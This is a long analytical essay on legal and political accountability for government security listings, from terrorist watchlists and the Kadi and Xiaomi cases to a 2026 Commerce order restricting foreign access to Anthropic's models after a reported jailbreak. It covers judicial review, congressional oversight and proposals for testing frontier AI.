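Two years later, the Inspector General examined how the FBI adds and removes names in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009). FBI policy was to nominate everyone under investigation for international terrorism, even at the preliminary stage, and generally to remove them when the case closed. Auditors checked 216 investigations at three field offices. In 15% of the investigations, agents had failed to nominate a suspect. In 8% of the closed cases, they had never removed the person, and in 72%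 they had not done so on time.

The auditors also obtained all 68,669 identities from the FBI. About 35% of them, some 24,000, were linked to cases with no current terrorism classification. In a sample of these, many belonged to people whom the FBI had been right to list at first but should have removed when their cases closed. One former suspect had stayed on the watchlist for nearly five years. Some other people had been put on the watchlist with little or no information connecting them to terrorism.

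The figures are old, and three field offices cannot represent the whole FBI. The FBI also improved in at least one respect. According to Courthouse News, a 2014 follow-up audit found no suspects whom agents had failed to nominate.

More recent figures come from *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. It covers complaints that Americans and permanent residents filed between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 of the roughly 20,000 complaints were related to the watchlist. In 21 of these, officials had confused the person with somebody else. The other 268 people were on the list. The government removed 88 of them, about a third, moved nine to a less restrictive category, and left 171 where they were.

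A government may remove someone from the list because the original information was false, or because the person has since broken off contact with a suspect. A decision to keep someone on the list does not prove that the suspicion is correct, since the government is reviewing its own listing. Just Security suggests that officials would take more care if they also had to record "mitigating information", which presumably means facts in the person's favour.

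An audit of Afghan evacuees did not depend on complaints, which matters because people who complain may be more likely to be innocent than others on the list. It covered 55 evacuees on the watchlist. Amu TV reports that some were already listed when they reached the United States and that officials flagged others after they arrived. By July 2024 the government had removed 46 of them because it no longer had concerns about them, and nine were still on the list. The group is small, and officials had listed some of its members during a chaotic evacuation. But the FBI investigated these cases individually, and other lists might also shrink a good deal if someone checked each entry.

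### The United Nations and Mr Kadi

A committee of the UN Security Council keeps a list of people and organisations that it associates with al-Qaida or Islamic State. Every member state must freeze their assets and stop listed individuals from entering. An independent Ombudsperson, a post the Council created in December 2009, reviews requests for removal from the list.

The United Nations (2024) reported that 102 requests had completed this process and that 71 of them, or 70%, had succeeded. One request can cover several names, so the 70 successful requests counted in the previous UN report had removed 65 people and 28 organisations.

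The 70% figure shows that many listings do not survive independent review. Without such a review, most of the people removed would probably have stayed on the list for longer. But the figure does not mean that 70% of the whole list is wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to apply. The Ombudsperson also asks whether there are grounds for a listing now, rather than when the committee made it, so somebody who left al-Qaida 15 years ago can succeed even if the committee was right to list him.

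Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was one of those who succeeded. The committee listed him in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets because the UN required it. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's measure against him because the EU had never told him the evidence against him, so he could not answer it and no court could check it. The EU then gave him a short summary of the committee's reasons and kept the freeze in place.

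In 2013 the court examined each reason in that summary. It found that each one was either too vague or lacked evidence that could stand up to Kadi's detailed replies. By then the UN committee had removed him from its list, 11 years after adding him.

The court found that the EU could not support its claims about Kadi, but it did not find him innocent of every link to terrorism. The EU had relied on the UN committee, and the committee relies on information from the governments that propose names. When each authority trusts the one before it, agreement among dozens of governments may be based on a single file that most of them have never read.

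### Xiaomi and the chilli sauce

In January 2021 the Pentagon put Xiaomi, the world's third-largest maker of smartphones, on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies". Americans could no longer buy its shares and would have to sell the ones they had. The Pentagon gave no explanation until Xiaomi sued, when the Pentagon's lawyers produced a two-page memorandum. Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia examined it in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021).

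The memorandum misquoted the law and relied on two facts from Xiaomi's annual report. One was that the company was investing heavily in 5G networks and AI, which the Pentagon considers essential to modern warfare. Contreras replied that every serious phone maker was doing the same, and that by this reasoning the Pentagon could list almost any Chinese technology company.

The other fact was that Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, had received a state award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004, including the heads of an infant formula company and a well-known chilli sauce brand.

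Contreras acknowledged that courts give the government extra deference on national security, but he still found the Pentagon's evidence far from sufficient and suspended the restrictions in March. By then the listing had cost Xiaomi's shareholders about $10 billion in market value. The Pentagon agreed in May to drop the designation, a week after a similar setback in the same court over another Chinese company (Thompson Hine's *DOD Agrees to Drop Chinese Company from CCMC List* (2021)). The court cancelled the designation on 25 May (Willkie's *OFAC publishes frequently asked question regarding Xiaomi Corporation* (2021)).

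The Pentagon may have had better evidence that it did not want to reveal, but its lawyer told the court that it did not plan to use any other evidence. The two sides also disagreed about what the label meant. The law covers companies "affiliated with" the Chinese military or a government ministry. The Pentagon thought that a common purpose could be enough, while Contreras required common ownership or control. Whether the government had made a mistake depended partly on how a judge read one word, as in the two rulings on Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

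The Pentagon had put 35 companies on this list by the end of 2020, before it added Xiaomi. The two companies that won in court in the spring of 2021 may have been unusual, since a company with a strong case has more reason to sue. The evidence against the others may have been stronger, or it may have been just as weak but never reviewed by a judge.

### The mistakes that nobody counts

All these figures depend on somebody noticing a possible mistake. The American government normally refuses to confirm or deny that a person is on the terrorist watchlist, because a suspect who knew could destroy evidence or change his behaviour. But an innocent person who doesn't know about a listing can't complain about it. GAO's figures also leave out foreigners living abroad, who may learn only that their visa was refused. The number of successful complaints is therefore probably far below the number of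 mistaken listings, even if complaints succeed more often than they would if everyone on the list complained.

The dangerous people a list misses are even harder to count. The 15% in the 2009 audit included only suspects the FBI was already investigating. An attack sometimes reveals a missed threat. On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him, and his name was in an intelligence database, but he was not on the no-fly list.

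The list grew sharply after that attack. Officials have a strong incentive to list too many people, because they face public inquiries if they miss a bomber and, at most, a lawsuit years later if they wrongly list a student. Adding names after Detroit may still have been justified, because if H is the destruction of a full airliner, a rule can be worthwhile even if it stops many innocent travellers.

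An acceptable error rate also depends on what a list is for. Some people on the terrorist watchlist only get an extra search at the airport, while Kadi could not use his own money. What counts as an error also varies, because many labels require so little. Americans can be on part of the watchlist just for having a connection to a suspect, and Commerce listed Megaspeed only for posing a risk. Labels like these can be accurate even if the person or company never does anything wrong.

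A rule about a whole nationality can exclude someone without any mistake in her case. Ibrahim could eventually show that an agent had filled in a form wrongly, but a Canadian nurse who lost access to Fable in June had no such mistake to point to, because the order applied to her as a foreigner.

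## Who can review or overturn these decisions today?

The Canadian nurse couldn't say that officials had mistaken her for someone else, but she could have argued that the whole order was unlawful. She would then have needed someone with the power to overturn it. Very few people had that power in June 2026, mainly because Congress decided decades ago to keep courts from reviewing most export controls.

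### Why export orders are hard to challenge

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires most American agencies to publish a draft of a new rule, take comments and explain their choice. It also lets people harmed by a decision ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. The agency then has to defend its reasoning with the evidence it had when it made the decision.

When the Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it is exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review (50 U.S.C. 4821). A company therefore can't win a challenge simply by showing that Commerce relied on weak evidence.

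Penalties are an exception, because Commerce must offer a hearing before it fines anyone. In theory, Anthropic could have kept Fable online, waited for Commerce to seek a fine and argued its case at the hearing. But wilful violations of the act are crimes, so its executives would have risked up to 20 years in prison if their legal argument failed.

The exemption is older than the 2018 act. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted that the 1979 export law was the only major export-control statute with such an exemption from judicial review. There are sensible reasons for it. A machine tool exported during a lawsuit will not come back, and a judge may know little about the army that wants it. If the Fable jailbreak was as dangerous as officials believed, leaving the model online during a month of hearings could have allowed the harm they were trying to prevent.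 That risk is a good reason to let an order take effect at once, but not to stop a court from examining the evidence a month later.

Section 4821 lacks even the older law's statement that Congress wanted the public to have a chance to comment on export regulations where practicable (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, 2000).

### What a judge can still decide

A company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside their legal powers ("ultra vires"). Federal courts can hear both kinds of claim without relying on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action*.

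Claims that an agency exceeded its legal authority, known as ultra vires claims, rarely succeed. In July 2020 Commerce put Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. The company denied the allegation, asked Commerce to remove it from the list, and sued while still listed. Commerce's own regulations require "specific and articulable facts" for a listing. According to Midpage's case summary, *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd*, the government argued that it did not have to disclose the detailed facts to the company. The trial court refused to suspend the listing.

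The D.C. Circuit rejected the appeal too, in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). Judge Katsas wrote that opinion and later wrote the majority opinion against Anthropic. Under the 2022 ruling, a company must show that Commerce plainly violated a clear and specific prohibition in the statute. So although Commerce must have facts before it lists a company, the company may never see them and a court will hardly ever check them. Moloney (2025), a law review comment, argues that the committee behind the Entity List should give listed parties reasons based on facts.

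The same year, the court rejected FedEx's challenge to Commerce's power to hold it liable for unknowingly helping customers break export rules. According to Justia's *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022), the judges relied partly on deference to the executive in national security. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 2009 that an ultra vires claim was "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

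This test would have protected the June order despite its weak legal basis. A judge who concluded that Commerce had probably misread the export statute could still have had to uphold the order, because the misreading was not plain enough. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous statutes, which may make judges more willing to call a misreading plain. But a year later the Court confirmed that ultra vires claims are only for extreme cases.

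Constitutional claims are harder for Congress to keep out of court. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a man the CIA had dismissed for being gay could bring constitutional claims even though the statute barred ordinary review. The most useful precedent for a company is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). President Obama had ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

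Anthropic could have made a similar demand in June. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence without explaining which military-intelligence uses Fable and Mythos would serve. The government would have answered that in urgent cases the hearing can come afterwards, an argument the D.C. Circuit accepted in September when it ruled on the Pentagon's label.

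The Constitution protected the nurse if she was living in Ohio on a work visa, but almost certainly not if she was in Toronto, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners abroad have no rights under it. American customers could have argued that the First Amendment protects their right to receive information, but no court had to decide whether that right covers a chatbot's answers.

### How much weight judges give to officials

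Even when a court can hear a claim, the executive starts with an advantage because courts give weight to its judgement, especially about national security. This practice is called judicial deference.

Government lawyers often rely on *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base in Washington state when the Navy refused him a security clearance, citing old criminal convictions and a drinking problem. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board that hears federal workers' appeals could not review whether the refusal was right. A clearance depends on a prediction about how somebody will behave, and the majority thought outsiders were badly placed to second-guess it. The ruling concerned only that board's power to review clearance decisions, but lawyers have since cited it to argue that courts should stay out of security matters altogether.

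In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American group wanted to teach Kurdish militants how to resolve disputes peacefully and petition the United Nations. A statute made it a crime to give "material support", including training, to a listed terrorist organisation. The group argued that its lessons were harmless speech. The Supreme Court upheld the ban six to three, because Congress and the executive had concluded that any such help could free resources for violence. The majority accepted that the government must sometimes act on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence". Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, wanted evidence that teaching these particular skills would lead to violence.

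The same reasoning helped the government in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had passed a law that would ban the video app unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. Officials feared that Beijing could use ByteDance to collect data on the app's 170 million American users. TikTok replied that the government had not shown that this had happened. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously, giving considerable weight to the government's prediction.

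A future defender of an order like Lutnick's would certainly cite all three cases, but the last two support it less than they seem to. In both, the justices deferred to a judgement that Congress had debated and written into a statute, and an official's prediction deserves more weight if other people have tested it first. In June, by contrast, a single department acted by private letter on the same day it raised its concerns with the company.

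The Anthropic rulings show how much depends on the judge. Lin wrote that an empty invocation of national security "is not a blank check" (Dent, 2026, *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'*). A month later, the D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for excluding the same company (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Both courts could at least examine the Pentagon's evidence, because the procurement laws lack the export act's broad exemption. Judges therefore had the least power to review the order with the widest effect, which closed Fable to the whole world.

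### Secret evidence

American judges may sometimes read classified evidence that the government's opponent in the case never sees. This protects sources but leaves nobody to point out errors in the evidence to the judge. In the TikTok case, the government offered the Supreme Court such evidence, but the justices decided without it. Justice Gorsuch wrote that he was glad, because secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns.

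A more basic problem with the June order was that a court might have found little on paper to examine. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) emphasises that officials presented their evidence to Anthropic verbally. Commerce could have written up its reasons later, but a memorandum produced for a lawsuit is much weaker evidence of what officials knew when they acted than a record made at the time.

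Judges are also reluctant to press the White House for its records. In a prosecution over smuggled Nvidia chips, Judge Kenneth Hoyt in Houston demanded nonpublic White House communications about chip sales to China. On 15 June he withdrew the demand and accepted that prosecutors had disclosed enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

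### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic did not sue over the June order, but one of its customers did. Anthropic was already fighting the government in two courts, and it needed Commerce's agreement to get its models back quickly. It publicly thanked the administration for its "ongoing partnership".

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to throw out the order, and said it would also seek a temporary block. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that its development team included Canadians working from Canada. Legion had a better case than most American customers because Lutnick's letter shut out those developers. The government could have told an all-American firm that the order never covered it and that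 Anthropic had chosen to cut off its access.

Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the government had exceeded its powers under both the export act and the sanctions law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable's answers were "informational materials", which are exempt from sanctions. Lutnick had not relied on the sanctions law, so Legion was presumably trying to stop the government from switching to it later. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That was probably a bit strong, since it could still use Anthropic's older models, but a small company can lose customers quickly if its product stops working properly.

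Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. The government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint, so it had not yet had to defend the controls in writing. Legion had dropped the case by the end of July.

Legion's case might have been able to continue. In *FBI v. Fikre*, the Supreme Court had refused to let the government end a no-fly case just by taking the plaintiff off the list, and Commerce had expressly reserved the right to restore its controls on Anthropic. But Commerce could have replied that it acted because of one flaw, which Anthropic had fixed, and that any new order would be based on new facts. Legion also had little left to win, since sovereign immunity makes it very hard to recover money for lost business from the federal government.

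One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court answered that question or decided whether a chatbot's reply to a foreigner is an export. If Commerce sends another such letter, the company that receives it will have to argue both questions from the beginning.

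Courts are also slow when the government keeps its restriction in place. The Pentagon's 180-day period for removing Claude began on 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny, and ended on 2 September, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled on whether the exclusion was lawful.

### Checks inside the executive

Other departments can catch a mistake if they review an order before it takes effect. A State Department official might have asked in June why an order about hostile intelligence services covered Britain. But no other department reviewed the letter, and Under Secretary Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that none had to.

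Kessler's other answers were less clear. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House before the order. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation itself, he said evaluation was the job of CAISI, the department's testing body, according to S&P Global (2026).

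If CAISI did assess Fable before the order, its findings would be the best evidence available. The only public account of its view is Anthropic's report that CAISI praised the safeguards. CAISI could have thought highly of them and still worried about what would happen if someone bypassed them, but it has never published an assessment that would justify the order. It is also part of the department that issued the order. Because CAISI can only test and advise, even a report that contradicted Lutnick would not have restored access to Fable.

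Britain's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when the order cut off its access, according to The Next Web. It was one of the few independent bodies that could have checked whether the danger was as great as US officials thought.

Commerce's regulations also usually allow someone directly harmed by a BIS decision to appeal to the Under Secretary. In this case, Under Secretary Kessler would have had to overrule his boss, Lutnick, to grant an appeal.

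Inspectors general are more independent. They can demand an agency's documents and publish what they find, as the Justice Department's did with the terrorist watchlist. But they can only recommend changes, and their audits usually take many months. The defence secretary can halt an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, but must tell Congress. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. An inspector general who wants to investigate a decision the president supports now has good reason to worry about being dismissed.

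### What Congress did

Congress can change the law, withhold money or make officials testify. Without its July hearing, the public might not have learned that other departments had no part in the June order. Kessler's testimony also partly answered the four House members who had written to Lutnick in June.

Members of both parties were unhappy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should be scrutinising BIS's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Funding is Congress's strongest leverage over the agency, and BIS wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

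Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Bill Huizenga, another Republican, asked why BIS had not acted on a letter that four committee chairmen sent in October 2025 about security risks in industries such as undersea cables. Those chairmen belonged to the president's own party and had waited nine months for action, so the members who wrote about Fable had little reason to expect more.

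Sending a private letter also let Commerce avoid the procedures that alert Congress. Under section 4821, the president must tell two committees in advance about any proposed change to the export regulations and explain it. Another law lets Congress cancel an agency's new rule by a simple majority vote, if the president signs the resolution or Congress overrides a veto. But Lutnick's letter changed no regulation, so it didn't require advance notice, and the second law generally doesn't cover a rule aimed at one company.

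Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next AI company come forward with a new model. Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in Trump's executive order. The review exemption therefore matters even when Commerce sends no letter, because a company that stays out of the voluntary scheme risks an order it can hardly challenge in court. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote after the June order that the people shaping AI policy faced "few effective constraints", and called on Congress to pass a law.

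Groups outside Congress had no more success. In September, a left-right coalition that the Center for Democracy and Technology helped lead asked the White House to publish the framework. The coalition had more than 25 members, according to Stan. By mid-October, the White House had still not published the text.

Anthropic got the June order lifted by negotiating, which took 18 days, far less than either of its lawsuits. But the company had the money and technical staff to satisfy officials, and it made promises about future models in return. Legion and the nurse had no part in those talks. The Center for Data Innovation says that because the settlement consisted of private letters, it left no published standard for what triggered the order or what resolved it. The think tank warns that companies may become less open about flaws if reporting them can lead to a recall.

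### A hospital in Lyon

If a hospital in Lyon had been using Fable to look for flaws in its network, it could not have applied for a licence, because under American rules only someone in the United States can apply to export from there. It could have sued in Washington, as Changji Esquel did, but it would have faced the same almost impossible test without any constitutional rights to rely on.

French courts would not have helped much either. A state generally can't be sued in another country's courts over its official acts. Europe's highest court could annul the freeze on Yassin Kadi's money because the EU had imposed it, but no European court can annul a letter from the US Commerce Department. The hospital could perhaps have claimed a refund from Anthropic, which had stopped serving it on the US government's orders.

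That leaves the World Trade Organization (WTO), where only governments can bring cases. Its main treaty on trade in goods lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each country decides for itself when this exception applies.

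A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019 in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Russia had blocked Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that it could check for itself whether an emergency existed, and that a country must invoke the exception in good faith. Russia still won, because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency and the panel left it a lot of freedom to decide what was necessary.

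The United States lost on the same point in December 2022. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged the tariffs that Trump imposed on steel and aluminium in 2018, citing national security. The WTO panels found no emergency in international relations that could justify the tariffs. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no judges left because the United States had blocked new appointments for years. The appeals cannot be heard, so the rulings never became binding.

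France would have had a harder case than Norway did. Remote access to Fable looks more like a service than a good, and the WTO's treaty on services mainly protects foreign companies that want to sell into a market. It has no clear rule against a country stopping its own companies from selling abroad. If France had won anyway, the United States could have appealed in the same way.

### The main decisions of 2026

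The last column shows how long each restriction lasted before a court or official lifted it.

| Decision | Who decided | Notice beforehand | Reasons published | Where to challenge it | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic labelled a supply-chain risk under 10 U.S.C. 3252 (February–March) | Defense Secretary Hegseth | A threat and a three-day deadline, but no formal notice | A four-page memorandum, examined in court | Federal trial court | About six months; Lin set it aside on 27 August |
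| Claude excluded under 41 U.S.C. 4713 (March) | Hegseth | None; he declared the matter urgent | Sent to Anthropic on 19 March, then examined in court | D.C. Circuit only | Still in force; rehearing request undecided on 20 November |
| Foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 barred (12 June) | Commerce Secretary Lutnick | Phone calls the same day | None; Bloomberg obtained the letter | Ultra vires or constitutional claims only | 18 days; Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June |
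| GPT-5.6 limited to about 20 partners (26 June) | OpenAI, at the government's request | Talks with OpenAI; none for customers | No detailed reasons | No formal route, because it was officially voluntary | 12 days to the reported approval for a wide launch |
| Framework for covered frontier models (August) | White House and agencies | Briefings for selected companies | None; the text was still secret in mid-October | The executive order creates no enforceable rights | No correction |
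| Megaspeed and six other companies put on the Entity List (November) | Commerce, through an interagency committee | None required | A finding of "significant risk" | Written request to the same committee; very limited court review | No correction by late November |

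## When is the power to define a threat legitimate?

Even if Legion had continued its case and a judge had ruled the June order legal, a nurse in Toronto could still have asked what gave an American cabinet secretary the right to treat her as a risk, and why she should accept his decision. Political theorists have long argued about this kind of question, and some doubt that rules can answer it.

### How an issue becomes a threat

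In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization, which explains how an issue becomes a security matter. Somebody with standing, usually an official, declares that something people value, such as the state, faces a threat to its survival. The speaker adds that normal procedures are too slow and asks for exceptional measures. This is only a "securitizing move" unless the audience accepts it, in which case the speaker can break rules that would otherwise apply. The audience may be the voters, a parliament or a few senior colleagues.

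AI developers made some of these moves themselves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published two days before the June order, Amodei compared today's frontier models to aircraft but warned that later ones might look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials".

On 12 June, officials hardly had to persuade anybody. The letter was private, and customers learned of it when the models disappeared. This is consistent with the theory, since Buzan and his colleagues observe that once a society has accepted a kind of threat, agencies can keep acting on it without making the case again. Congress had given Commerce standing powers over dangerous exports in 2018, so Lutnick only had to apply them to the models.

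But some threats are real whether or not anyone talks about them. A flaw in an insulin pump's software can kill a patient even if no politician has ever mentioned it. Buzan and his colleagues don't deny this, but they study how claims of danger succeed rather than whether the claims are true, partly because they doubt that analysts can measure threats objectively. Their theory therefore helps to explain the June order but can't be used to judge whether it was justified, because it describes true and false alarms in the same way. Rita Floyd tries to fill this gap in *The Morality of Security* (2019). She argues that exceptional measures are just only if, among other conditions, the threat really exists, which means somebody has to check whether it does.

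### The sovereign who names the enemy

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist, believed that only the people whose way of life is at stake can tell whether a stranger threatens it, so no neutral judge can settle the question. In *Political Theology* (1922), he defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, the emergency in which normal law stops applying. In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), he argued that politics depends on telling friends from enemies, and that the state decides who its enemies are, at home as well as abroad. A group need not be wicked or a business rival to be an enemy, as long as it is so alien that a fight to the death with it is possible.

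Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and a year later he defended Hitler's murder of political opponents as lawful. That is a good reason to be wary of his theory, but it doesn't disprove it. He was right that no statute can list every danger in advance. In 2018, for example, Congress could not have described a jailbreak of Fable.

Schmitt's argument also requires that nobody may examine the decision afterwards, which doesn't follow. The June order is a counterexample. If new test results and a repair could persuade Lutnick to lift it, a judge or an independent engineer could have assessed them too.

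### The case for leaving it to the executive

Alexander Hamilton gave a more moderate defence in *Federalist* No. 70 (1788). He argued that one person can act with a decisiveness, speed and secrecy that a group can't match, and is also easier to hold responsible, because committee members can blame each other. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule update the argument in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that judges should defer to the government in an emergency because judges know less and move more slowly, so their interference is more likely to make policy worse than better.

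The argument from speed fits the June order best if the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials believed. The argument from secret intelligence fits less well because the known evidence came from Amazon, not from intelligence agencies, unless Semafor's anonymous source was right about a China-linked group.

Electoral accountability is the weakest part of the case, even though Lutnick answers to an elected president and Amodei does not. Voters can't punish a decision they know nothing about, and the government never published the June letter. Hamilton's point about responsibility therefore counts against a secret framework. Elections also give no recourse to most of the people the order shut out, because they can't vote in the United States.

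### Living at somebody's mercy

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes. The master could interfere tomorrow for any reason he likes, so the slave has to keep him in a good mood. One common view of freedom counts this slave as free because there is no interference. Pettit calls the slave's condition domination, which a person suffers whenever somebody else has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces the power holder to consider the person's interests and views.

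Pettit objects to state power only when it is arbitrary, and he thinks it stops being arbitrary when the people under it can effectively contest it. To do that, they need to know the grounds of a decision, have a way to object, and get a hearing from somebody who can change the outcome.

On this view, the June order continued to do harm after Fable came back. Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls, so Anthropic still has reason to please the department. OpenAI, which had received no order, held back GPT-5.6 when officials asked.

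The American government reasons in much the same way when it depends on someone else. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* discusses a national security memorandum of 5 June that tells agencies to make sure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability to prevent use of" AI systems their staff rely on. The essay points out that a week later Washington made Anthropic cut allied governments off from AI systems their own staff relied on.

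Pettit's theory is mainly about citizens who share control of their own government, so it applies better to Legion than to a nurse in Toronto. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane ask when bodies with power across borders, such as the World Trade Organization, have a right to make rules, given that there is no world electorate to approve them. They argue that such a body must have the continuing consent of democratic states, not persist in serious injustice, do more good than the feasible alternatives, and keep to its own stated purposes and procedures. It must also give outsiders enough information to check whether it meets these conditions, and be open to challenge when it doesn't.

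Applying this to one country's Commerce Department is a stretch, because the department never claimed global authority. But a licence rule for a model with customers in most countries works rather like a global regulation, and no other democracy had agreed to it.

Buchanan and Keohane's earlier article, *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), comes closer to the problem. A state that attacks to prevent a future danger is acting on a prediction, like an official who restricts a suspected bad actor. They propose that the state should present its evidence to others before attacking and let an impartial body examine the facts afterwards. If its claims turn out to be unjustified, it should bear some of the cost. Nobody publicly examined the June order in this way, although doing so would have been fairly safe after the repair.

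### Six tests

These arguments support a short set of questions about any restriction on a suspected threat:

1. Did officials publish a standard beforehand, so that people could tell what would trigger a restriction?
2. Can somebody independent of those officials check the evidence?
3. Do the people affected get reasons specific enough to answer?
4. Do officials treat like cases alike?
5. Can the people affected appeal to someone with the power to reverse the decision?
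6. Does the restriction end on a fixed date unless officials justify it again?

The test of expiry follows from the executive's own argument. If officials may skip normal procedure only because there is an emergency, they should return to it when the emergency ends. The six tests make mistakes easier to find and give the people who lose a reason to accept the result, although an order that passes all six can still be a mistake and a secret order can turn out to be right.

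The June order had a weak claim to legitimacy. Lutnick cited published provisions, but none of them specifies how capable a model or how serious a jailbreak must be to justify restrictions, and Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless". Katie Moussouris was independent and had read Amazon's findings, but no official procedure gave her any say. Anthropic received the legal grounds for the order but not the facts behind them. The company had almost no way to appeal, and the order was to last "until further notice".

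Whether officials treated like cases alike is more debatable. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models found the same flaws, yet they stayed on sale. The government could answer that it started with Fable because somebody had just broken into it. That was a fair reason, but it got weaker as the test results came in. Just Security also quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, who called the order "baffling" and pointed out that the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China while it cut off close allies from a model.

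Some tests are harder to meet on the first day than others. Lutnick could have set an expiry date in one sentence. An independent review takes time, so its absence on 12 June is excusable. It is harder to excuse by 26 June, because officials had by then found time to compile a list of approved organisations.

### Amodei's plan

In his June essay, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model or reverse its release. Amodei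 would limit this power to those four risks and wants protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's more detailed version of the proposal, the Advanced AI Framework.

This plan would have let the government withdraw Fable in June, because cyberattacks are on the list, but only after an outside assessment. A competent assessor would presumably have asked what other models could do with the same prompts, a comparison Anthropic later had to run on its own.

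The essay gives less detail on emergencies and doesn't explain what officials may do in the days between the discovery of a flaw and the end of the assessment. The dispute on 12 June was entirely about that period. The essay also doesn't specify what the protections against favouritism would be. Amodei runs one of the companies the testers would judge, so it matters a great deal who chooses and pays them.

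Georgetown researcher Helen Toner warned in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that testers will be under pressure to finish quickly if they test a model just before its launch. She would prefer regular assessments of the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter, because a model can leak or be misused before its release. If such assessments had been under way in June, officials could have compared Amazon's report with a recent independent assessment of Mythos.

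One of Amodei's smaller proposals is that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as whatever the government may use in that action. This would have mattered to Legion, which was suing the government. From 26 June some federal agencies could use Mythos 5, while Legion had only older models.

### Two bills in Congress

In late July, House members introduced two bipartisan bills. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte, the Democrat Lori Trahan and others, would create a system of audits and disclosure for frontier developers, and its Section 8 would add an emergency power. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page, the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large developers to be able to slow down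 or shut off their systems, and would let the government order them to do so.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
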